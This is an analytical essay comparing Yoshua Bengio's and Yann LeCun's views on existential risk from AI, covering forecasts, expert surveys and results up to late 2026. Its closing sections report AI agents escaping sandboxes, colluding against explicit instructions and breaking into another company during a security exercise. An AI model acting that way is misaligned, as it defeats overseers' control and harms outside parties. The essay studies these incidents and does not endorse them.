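LeCun considers the danger smaller than the word "intrinsically" suggests. According to Park, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning makes such answers rare without ruling them out. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the system can do when it goes wrong, and LeCun added that outside mathematics and software, present AI mostly reproduces what people already know.

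Confidence in a design doesn't seem to determine how worried either man is. In 2023 LeCun said nobody knew whether his solution would work, yet he wasn't worried. By 2026 Bengio was very confident that a solution was possible, but companies were still building agents by the methods he distrusts. In September he wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had recently escaped containment and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". Three weeks later LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction.

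## Is the disagreement about dates, control or motives?

Bengio told Business Insider on 2 November 2023 that LeCun accepted that human-level AI was plausible and "could take a few years to a few decades". Bengio said he completely agreed with that timeline, but he objected to LeCun's assurance that AI would not be a problem, saying "he doesn't know — nobody knows".

LeCun's remarks from that year roughly fit this description. At a press event in Paris in June, he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* summarised his estimate as years if not decades. In his Senate testimony that July, Bengio (2023) counted LeCun among the researchers who had revised their estimates, but gave no figures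 for LeCun.

Bengio and LeCun disagreed about dates, but not by enough to explain how differently they judge the danger. Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. LeCun said in March 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much more.

### How much would a change of date matter?

The risk from superhuman AI over the next 20 years is the product of two probabilities:

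P(disaster) = P(superhuman AI within 20 years) × P(disaster if it exists)

Bengio worked out his own estimate in a similar way. In 2023 he said he "got around, like, 20 percent probability" of a catastrophe, a remark reprinted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It. He started with a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. He thought it more than 50% likely that people or the AI itself would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, and he gave humanity perhaps a 50% chance of holding off such attacks. Multiplying these figures gives 20% if the second is 80%.

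*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the probability of "doom" as 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun, so Bengio's estimate is at least 2,000 times higher. The list combines estimates from several sources, and the people on it don't all define "doom" the same way. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put the probability below 1%. With that figure, the gap could be as small as about twentyfold.

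The numbers in the table below are illustrative, not either man's forecast. In it, both men assign a 50% chance to superhuman AI within 20 years, but their estimates of what would happen next differ by a factor of 2,000.

| Illustration | Superhuman AI within 20 years | Disaster if it exists | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| LeCun | 50% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| LeCun, if he became certain about the date | 100% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
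| Bengio, if he came to think it unlikely so soon | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| LeCun, if he came to share Bengio's view of control | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Dates alone can't explain the gap between LeCun's and Bengio's estimates of the risk. If LeCun were certain that superhuman AI would arrive early, his estimate would only double. Bengio's would still be 400 times LeCun's original figure if he thought an early arrival was a fifth as likely as he does. For dates to explain the whole gap, LeCun would have to put the chance of superhuman AI within 20 years at 0.025%, which is incompatible with thinking it could take "a few years to a few decades."

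The two probabilities are partly linked, because a later date leaves more time to learn how to control the machine. Bengio's shorter timeline alarmed him in 2023 mainly because it left less time for that work. Dates therefore explain much of why he changed his mind, but little of his disagreement with LeCun.

The chance of disaster also depends on what kind of superhuman AI gets built. LeCun has called language models "intrinsically unsafe". Suppose he thought a superhuman language model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a machine of his own design would have none. To put the overall chance of disaster at 0.02% or less, he would have to be at least 99.8% sure of a technical forecast, that superhuman AI won't be a language model.

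### Who has to prove what?

Taylor reported that LeCun told reporters in Paris, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He said much the same to The Hub that month. This approach works only if somebody realizes in time that the project is unsafe and is able to stop it.

LeCun thinks people can be trusted to test a superintelligence before turning it on. He told TIME that skipping this step would be as stupid as putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight. His optimism depends at least as much on how he expects companies and engineers to behave as on how he expects the machines to behave.

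In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio has an imaginary sceptic ask whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. "I used to think exactly like this," he answered, but he thought a technology with more than 100 million users was well past that stage. He added that people had proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, and that rules on biological agents can apply regardless of the exact pathogen. Licensing, audits and tests for dangerous abilities could similarly apply to AI of any design. The rules on pathogens are the better example, since the early proposals on atomic power did not prevent the atomic bomb.

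Bengio and LeCun also disagree about who should have to provide evidence. Bengio told Insider it was dangerous to dismiss the risk "without any strong evidence that it can't happen". If that standard is taken literally, nobody could meet it for any powerful technology. LeCun is willing to restrict a product once a trial reveals real harm, but that evidence could come too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

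In 2023 the only systems Bengio wanted to limit access to were superhuman ones that their makers couldn't demonstrate were safe. By October 2026 he was writing that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". He can hardly have meant this literally, because his organisation, LawZero, is building advanced AI and can't reduce the risk to zero.

The burden of proof can matter even when two people agree on the probability. A 0.01% chance of extinction could justify quite expensive precautions. Someone who accepts that figure could still oppose them, believing that they would do more harm than they prevented or that such a small estimate is too unreliable to guide policy. LeCun warns that precautions could do harm by slowing progress and concentrating power.

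### How did other researchers respond to ChatGPT?

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It ran one survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and another in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading venues. The 2022 survey had about a quarter as many participants, from two of those venues.

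| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of this | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that this happens because people can't control AI | 10% | 10% |

The 50% date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year. The median estimates of danger didn't change. Researchers as a group therefore changed their dates in the same direction as Bengio without becoming more worried, which suggests that dates and danger are largely separate questions.

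However, neither question about extinction set a deadline, so a researcher who had always expected superhuman AI eventually could bring the date forward without changing their estimate of the total risk. Unlike Bengio, the typical respondent apparently didn't conclude that an earlier date left too little time to work on control.

The survey also described Russell's argument that a machine may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. About 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems. This is close to LeCun's view that safety work should be part of designing the machines it is meant to protect people from.

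These numbers depend heavily on wording. Respondents asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away. The 50% date for machines doing every *occupation* was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for every *task*. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied nearly a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events. Part of a 2,000-fold gap between two scientists could therefore come from how each uses very small numbers, and LeCun may give a tiny percentage to mean that the risk isn't worth worrying about.

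Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused because he thought many of the questions assumed a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Refusals like his could make the estimates too high.

### What worries researchers when nobody suggests an answer?

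O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of respondents named existential risk. About 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% the effect on jobs.

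O'Donovan and colleagues think this corrects an excessive focus on distant, speculative risks. It does show that most researchers, unlike Bengio now, don't put extinction first. But someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation that is already spreading, so the result is compatible with the estimates Grace and colleagues collected. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted alignment and control separately, at 4%. In April 2023 Bengio might well have answered "disinformation".

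O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. LeCun's doubts about language models are compatible with caution, so they can't by themselves explain his lack of concern.

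### What happened when the two sides argued for eight weeks?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to test whether they would agree if they understood each other better, which surveys can't show. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously.

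Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, discussed it online and by video call, and could summarise each other's arguments well by the end.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
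| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

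Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its estimate of the chance of powerful AI gives about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. These figures are rough because medians don't combine exactly, but the disagreement closely resembles the illustration with Bengio and LeCun. Both groups expect powerful AI, yet their estimates of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

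The groups did disagree about one date, by 405 years. The sceptics expected a long delay between machines that do most mental work and machines that run the world. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many less common tasks would always require people. LeCun also expects slow, gradual change, and he puts even more weight on what machines can't yet do in the physical world. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome over 1,000 years, which is far higher than the negligible risk he describes.

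The study defined catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which billions of people survived but AI made all the important decisions would not count, although Bengio would call it a catastrophe. The groups might have been closer if the definition had included such a world.

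Rosenberg and colleagues found that the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Bengio's argument about rogue AI has several steps, and LeCun usually answers such arguments by pointing to how engineers have made real machines safe.

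This supports the explanation based on control and burden of proof, although the size of the risk estimate still matters. A sceptic in the study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. People with different estimates can therefore agree about what to do if both estimates are high enough to justify acting, but LeCun considers his own too low for that.

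### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he emailed. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

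About 42% of survey respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so dates matter to many people. But 77% still thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, and the AI safety researchers in the sample were much more likely to think so than the academics. Bengio and LeCun follow the same pattern, since Bengio takes existing methods more seriously as a route to human-level AI and is also more worried.

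Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental goals well or fairly well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

However, the link with instrumental goals was weak. Knowing about them correlated at −0.23 with thinking people overstated catastrophic risks, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The sample included very few safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme for people interested in AI safety, who would be expected both to know the terms and to worry. When Field had participants read a short passage, such as one by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, their views hardly changed.

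Unfamiliarity also can't explain LeCun's view, since he argued with Russell about instrumental goals in 2019. He doesn't fit either cluster very well. Like the "agent" cluster, he expects future machines to be smarter than people and to pursue objectives, but he thinks people will be able to control them.

### What does Bengio say about his own motives?

In his August 2023 essay, Bengio suggested that researchers find the danger hard to accept because it threatens how they see themselves. Most people want to believe their work does good, so they tend to brush aside the thought that it might be very destructive, or look for comforting arguments. He wrote that he had been "looking the other way" himself, and he thought biases were probably still affecting his judgement. He asked people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

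Bengio mentioned a personal motive, his love for his grandson, who was then 20 months old. That is a good reason to take a risk seriously, but it isn't evidence of how likely the risk is. People can overestimate a danger out of fear for a child or underestimate it out of pride in their career.

In October 2026 Bengio described his earlier attitude more harshly, writing that he used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. When ChatGPT came out, he wrote, the cognitive dissonance "became too much", and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

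Bengio's 2023 essay describes a slower change than the sudden awakening in the letter, and as late as the Munk Debate he was still only thinking of redirecting his research. He may have simplified the story over time, and a sudden awakening suits a letter meant to persuade readers to leave their jobs. His earlier account is probably more reliable because he wrote it within a few months of the events.

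Bengio's account plausibly explains why he ignored arguments he had understood since at least 2019, but it can't show that those arguments are correct. A researcher who had stopped worrying about AI could equally say that fear had once clouded their judgement.

### What motives does LeCun see in others?

LeCun has offered several explanations for why people warn about AI. In 2023 he blamed lobbying by the heads of AI companies, whom he thought Bengio and Hinton were inadvertently helping. In October 2026 he told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruists, whose movement he called "super toxic". He said that "paranoia" led effective altruists working at AI companies to make poor decisions. He also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist.

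These explanations differ because a lobbyist exaggerates a danger for commercial gain, while someone who is deluded believes in it. LeCun also told Forlini that the executives' warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings harm the industry, commercial interest is a less convincing reason for making them, although an executive could still hope that regulation would be worth the bad publicity.

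Neither explanation fits Bengio well. He wasn't running an AI company in 2023, and he wanted rules that would restrict the same companies LeCun accused of seeking regulation.

LeCun's suspicion of effective altruists is more relevant to the research on expert opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey by Grace and colleagues, and Open Philanthropy funded the eight-week study and helped to choose its concerned participants. These ties could have affected the questions or the choice of people. But much of the eight-week study's evidence supports neither side, and its careful sceptics stayed sceptical after weeks of argument, which would have disappointed anyone hoping to convert them.

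### Does a new employer change their minds?

One way to check whether an employer's interests explain someone's view is to see whether the view changes when the job does. LeCun argued in 2019 that machines would have no drive to dominate. He still thought the danger was negligible after ChatGPT, and kept saying so after he left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs in December 2025. Bengio changed his mind in 2023, while he was still a professor in Montreal and the scientific director of Mila, and launched LawZero two years later.

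The check counts against the cruder accusations, that LeCun was only repeating Meta's position or that Bengio became worried because someone paid him to, but it can't rule out subtler influences. LeCun wrote those comments in 2019, before ChatGPT but almost six years after he joined Facebook. He still has a financial interest after leaving Meta. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AMI Labs builds world models for industry. The company would probably benefit if investors and customers decided that language models were a dead end, and strict rules on AI research could make its work harder.

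Bengio now has something at stake as well. LawZero started with $30 million, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, and has since attracted more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. In his October letter, Bengio wrote about a plan to secure billions more. Governments are unlikely to provide that money if they stop believing in the danger. The funding can't have caused his change of mind in 2023, but it could make another change harder.

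Friends and colleagues may matter more than money. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of whether participants would change their views by 2030 was whether their peers did. They thought people were probably treating their peers' judgement as information, not just conforming. Bengio credited Hinton with one of the main arguments that persuaded him. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention possible personality differences in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The sceptics replied to emails more often and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. With 11 people on each side, these are only suggestions for further research.

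Each man's confidence in his own research may also have biased him, and a change of employer wouldn't reveal that bias. Bengio's hopes for GFlowNets made human-level AI seem close to him in 2023, while LeCun's years of trouble with video made it seem further off to him.

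## How have their forecasts held up by December 2026?

Most of Bengio's and LeCun's forecasts can't be checked yet because their dates haven't passed. One of LeCun's has failed, another probably will, and the others are still open.

| Forecast | Made | Due | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object moves with the table it rests on | January 2022 | No date | Wrong |
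| LeCun: autoregressive LLMs will disappear within five years | June 2023 | June 2028 | Open, but unlikely to come true |
| Bengio: human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence | August 2023 | 2028 to 2043 | Open |
| LeCun, citing economists: AI will add about 0.6% a year to productivity | February 2026 | No date | Open |
| LeCun: within five years researchers will at best be on a good path to human-level AI | April 2026 | April 2031 | Open |

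### The object on the table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows the object will move too, but he believed no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a future "GPT-5000".

GPT-3.5, the text-trained model behind the first ChatGPT, could answer the question correctly, and so could GPT-4. They probably didn't memorise the answer from the interview, because most of their training text dates from before it. Even if LeCun is right that hardly anyone writes down the general rule, a model can evidently work it out from many specific cases that people do write about, such as waiters carrying trays and movers who forget to clear a shelf.

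A weaker version of his claim survives, which is that describing what will happen is easier than acting on it. The object keeps up with the table only if friction can accelerate it fast enough:

acceleration of the table < *μ* × *g*

Here *μ* measures the friction between the two surfaces and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If *μ* is 0.3, a table that accelerates faster than about 2.9 metres per second squared will slide out from under the object, which is how the tablecloth trick works. A language model can produce the formula, but a robot waiter has to guess *μ* by looking at a wet tray and adjust when a glass starts to slip. Most of LeCun's examples in 2026 involved skills like the waiter's.

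### The five-year bet

The deadline for LeCun's June 2023 forecast is still 18 months away. He told The Hub that autoregressive LLMs would give way to systems that were "more controllable, more steerable" and could perhaps reason and plan.

LeCun himself provided some of the best evidence against his bet. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that people had invested hundreds of billions in an industry that was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, an expectation he called "complete BS". He could be right about that and still lose his bet, because a technology can be extremely useful without reaching human level. The university took the more than $1 billion raised by AMI Labs as a sign that investors were coming round to his view, but it looks more like a hedge when compared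 with the hundreds of billions invested in the LLM industry.

Today's leading systems only partly resemble the ones LeCun criticised in 2023. They still write one token at a time, but developers have used reinforcement learning to train them to work through problems, and often connect them to programs that check the results.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) tested how much a checker helps. Language models alone were too unreliable to be much use in mathematical research, so the test had them write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It failed on more than 97% of the Erdős problems, but a failed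 proof does little harm if Lean rejects it. A much simpler agent, which alternated between writing and checking, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

LeCun had argued that accumulating errors doomed autoregressive models, and he expected a new design to replace them. Developers instead kept the models and added ways to catch the errors. He predicted that LLMs would disappear, but they are still central to the industry he criticises. He would have a good case if he had predicted only that nobody would rely on an LLM without added error checks for serious mathematics by 2028.

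### Bengio's 5 to 20 years

It is too early to judge Bengio's forecast. His range runs from August 2028 to August 2043, so it could have failed by now only if human-level AI had already arrived.

LeCun's April 2026 forecast conflicts with it for only a few years. He told the Brown audience that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it. That practically rules out human-level AI before April 2031. A 90% range normally leaves a 5% chance on each side. If Bengio's 90% is spread evenly over his 15 years, it comes to 6% a year, and so

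P(human-level AI by April 2031) = 5% + 2⅔ years × 6% = 21%

If human-level AI arrives before that date, that will therefore be strong evidence against LeCun. If it doesn't, that will be only weak evidence against Bengio, who on these numbers gave a 79% chance that it wouldn't. LeCun gave that outcome a chance of nearly 100%, so the odds would shift in his favour by a factor of only about 1.3. The even spread probably understates how strongly that outcome would count against Bengio, because it gives a 35% chance of human-level AI by August 2033, whereas he said in 2023 that he saw a 50% chance within a decade.

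In July 2025 LeCun said that getting onto a good path would take at least five years, and nine months later he still said it was five years away at best. This suggests that nothing in those nine months had made him think human-level AI was getting much closer, though he was using round numbers, so it doesn't show that he had become more pessimistic.

His best-known forecast of the year is vaguer. At the AI summit in Delhi in February, the moderator asked whether the smartest mind humanity has ever known would arrive in our lifetime. LeCun answered, "Maybe in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) contrasted this with Sam Altman, who had just suggested that early versions of superintelligence could emerge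 within a few years. LeCun's answer differs much less from Bengio's forecast. LeCun was 65 and will be 83 when Bengio's range ends in 2043, so he can say that superhuman AI will "possibly" not arrive in his lifetime and still easily accept a good chance that it will arrive by then.

If either LeCun or Bengio decides that human-level AI has arrived, the other may disagree. LeCun said in Delhi that no series of tests will show whether machines are more intelligent than people, because they already surpass people on a growing number of narrow tasks. He wanted to judge intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills and whether it can do a new task without training. He also expects no identifiable moment when the economy takes off. The economists' estimate of 0.6% a year amounts to a productivity gain of about 6% over a decade, which he called quite big. A sustained increase several times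 as large would count against his view that change will be gradual, even without an agreed test of intelligence.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step.

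The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the year's most famous result. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that OpenAI had announced 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem. Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

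The proof of the Riemann hypothesis bears on what Bengio and LeCun each thought AI lacked, though neither had made a forecast about the hypothesis. Mathematics is one of the clearest cases of System 2 reasoning. Before ChatGPT, Bengio thought such reasoning would need new ingredients, and GPT-4 made him suspect that it might not. The evidence for that suspicion was thin in 2023 but is much stronger now. LeCun was still listing mathematics among the weaknesses of LLMs in March 2024.

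The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it showed AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and argued that AGI wouldn't have needed such a guide. Alpöge's guidance is a good reason not to credit Claude with the whole proof. It is a weaker argument that Claude falls short of human-level AI, because human mathematicians need guidance too, as doctoral students do from their supervisors.

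### Paid work

Mathematics may be a special case, since the AI can use a computer to check whether it has succeeded. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers work with no such check. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

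A score of 41.3% is closer to parity than it sounds, because a second freelancer of equal skill doing the same projects would produce work at least as good as the first's only about half the time, or somewhat more often if there were many ties. But the model's failures may be concentrated in kinds of work it can hardly do at all, which an average would not show. A freelancer with the same gaps would turn down those projects.

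The index supports Bengio more than LeCun. In January 2026 Bengio said he had expected agents' abilities to improve and that they had done so exponentially, and the best score on the index rose by a factor of more than 16 in about a year. The score can't rise that much again, because the maximum is 100%. The projects come with a brief and are done on a computer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that agents can manage people, decide which projects are worth doing, or do physical work.

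### Twenty hours of driving

LeCun thinks the most important gap is in skills like driving. In Delhi he asked why AI could pass the bar exam and win mathematics olympiads when there were no domestic robots and no cars that could teach themselves to drive in 20 hours "like any 17 year old". He overstated his case when he added that "we don't even have self-driving cars", because Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities. But nobody is known to have built a car that learns to drive as quickly as a teenager.

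MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that LeCun also discussed self-driving cars in the same talk. Companies have millions of hours of recordings of people driving, and LeCun said a system should be able to learn to drive just by imitating them, but "That hasn't actually happened." One likely reason is that a small mistake puts the car somewhere a careful driver would rarely be, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A system that could predict the results of its actions would depend less on such examples, which is LeCun's case for world models.

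The comparison with a teenager exaggerates the gap. A million hours of driving is 50,000 times the teenager's 20 hours, but the teenager has also spent 17 years watching the world. At 4,000 waking hours a year, the rate LeCun used for a four-year-old, that is 68,000 hours, so a million hours is only about 15 times as much. A fairer test would be to train a model on general video and then give it 20 hours of driving practice. V-JEPA 2 had roughly that kind of training, but it learned only to pick things up and put them down.

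Even on the fairer comparison, LeCun seems to be right that current methods need far more practice than people do to learn physical skills. How much this counts against Bengio's forecast depends on whether the same weakness affects mental work. His forecast of human-level AI could come true without a robot that clears the table. LeCun regards quick learning as the essence of intelligence, so he takes the slow progress in driving as evidence about machines in general. The results on freelance work suggest that a system can do a lot of mental work without learning as quickly as people do.

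### LeCun's exceptions

LeCun has allowed for some of this progress. In Delhi he described LLMs as "mostly information retrieval systems" that give people easy access to what other people already know, much as libraries and search engines do. He made an exception for generating code and "maybe doing some type of mathematics", where he had the impression that they went beyond retrieval. In Seoul on 12 October, according to Park's report, he made an exception for mathematics and software development without the "maybe". OpenAI had published its 722 manuscripts six days earlier, but he had been making a version of the exception for nearly eight months, so he can't have invented it to explain them away.

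The reason he gave in Delhi was that reasoning in these areas largely consists of manipulating symbols, which he considers far easier than dealing with the physical world. Yudkowsky gave a different explanation after the Riemann proof. He thought the methods behind the proof should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test".

These explanations lead to different predictions. Controlling a simulated robot is easy to test but involves much more than manipulating symbols, so Yudkowsky would expect rapid progress there and LeCun would not. Legal argument is made of symbols but has no reliable test, so on LeCun's explanation alone it should be easier for AI than controlling the robot. Neither explanation easily accounts for progress in freelance work, because clients' projects are varied and nobody can check them automatically.

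LeCun's exceptions are also larger than they look. AI research is largely mathematics and software, so they include much of the work of building better AI. In his October letter, Bengio described the pace towards "recursive self improvement", meaning AI that improves AI, as relentless. LeCun could reply that research also needs experiments, computing power and good judgement about what to try, and that Alpöge supplied much of the judgement in the Riemann proof. Those needs would slow recursive self-improvement. But AI can speed up AI research without understanding how to drive, so its lack of physical skills offers little protection against that process.

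### Did the results change their minds?

Neither Bengio nor LeCun is known to have commented on the Riemann proof. Four days after the proof, CBS News published Bengio's warning that "we're racing towards huge dangers," but he had been giving similar warnings all autumn.

In Goldman's January interview, Bengio said that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and "had no notion of how we could fix the problem". He had since grown increasingly confident that researchers could find a technical solution "in a reasonable number of years", before misaligned AI systems became powerful enough to cause terrible problems. Goldman noted that few researchers who focus on catastrophic risks share this confidence. In October he was calling for a slowdown, but also wrote that he had "never been more confident" of being on the way to AI that people can control.

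Bengio's two statements fit together if he is confident that the problem can be solved but alarmed that there may not be enough time. He wrote that LawZero and others like it lacked time and people. A slowdown is most useful to someone who thinks a solution is possible but not close, because it would only postpone the disaster if control were impossible and would be unnecessary if a solution were nearly ready. His optimism is hard for outsiders to check, though, because it rests mainly on his own research programme, and he has been too hopeful about that before. In 2023 he thought his work on GFlowNets might supply what the large models lacked, but the models have since learned to prove theorems without it.

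LeCun's views changed less. His lists of what LLMs can't do got shorter, but his estimate of how long human-level AI might take did not. At Brown he said he expected a long wait because AI had proved "much harder than we thought" throughout its 70-year history. He had said in Delhi that after every new approach to AI, people had claimed that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years. This is a fair warning about forecasts of human-level AI, since all those whose dates have passed were too early. But progress in AI has not always been slower than expected. AI could handle language sooner than Bengio and many of his colleagues expected, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved about nine years sooner than forecasters expected.

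### Leaky sandboxes or loss of control?

Bengio and LeCun disagree more sharply about the 2026 incidents with AI agents than about dates. When Forlini asked LeCun about these incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, he called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and bad system design. He said the agents had only done what people asked, and the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

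Bengio described the same incidents as "loss of control." He wrote that companies had released agents that were "colluding with each other against explicit instructions" and doing things that would be crimes if a person did them.

They could both be right about the sandboxes. A hole in a sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it went through the hole. LeCun's answer is that the agents were following instructions. That is less reassuring than he makes it sound. Russell's coffee robot is dangerous because it does exactly what its owner asked for. Nobody is known to have wanted OpenAI's agents to break into another company. In Delhi, LeCun compared AI to a staff of assistants who "might be smarter than us" but will "do our bidding". But an employee who broke into another company to complete a security exercise set by their boss couldn't expect to be excused for following orders.

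LeCun's explanation also weakens his earlier assurances. Before the Munk Debate, he had counted on sandboxes to contain early versions of advanced AI. He also told The Hub that engineers struggled to keep even the best systems running for an hour without a crash, so such systems wouldn't take over the world any time soon. Three years later, he described the sandboxes as horribly designed. He can fairly say that better engineers would have built better ones, but his comparison with jets assumed competent engineers. If inspectors found that aircraft makers lacked a basic understanding of metal, they would probably ground the planes until the makers had learned it. In Seoul, less than two weeks after his interview appeared, LeCun opposed a slowdown.

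He deserves some credit for warning at Brown, three months before the break-in, that almost none of the agents companies were building could predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without being able to do so "might be dangerous". The warning fits the break-in if the agents didn't grasp what would follow, but it fits less well if they knew that what they were doing was forbidden and did it anyway.

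### What evidence would separate the two readings?

LeCun says the agents did what people asked, and Bengio says agents acted against explicit instructions. They may have different incidents in mind, but for any one incident this is largely a question of fact, and the company's records could answer much of it.

| Evidence | Points to bad sandboxes | Points to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' instructions | Nothing told them to stay inside | They had a clear order to stay inside |
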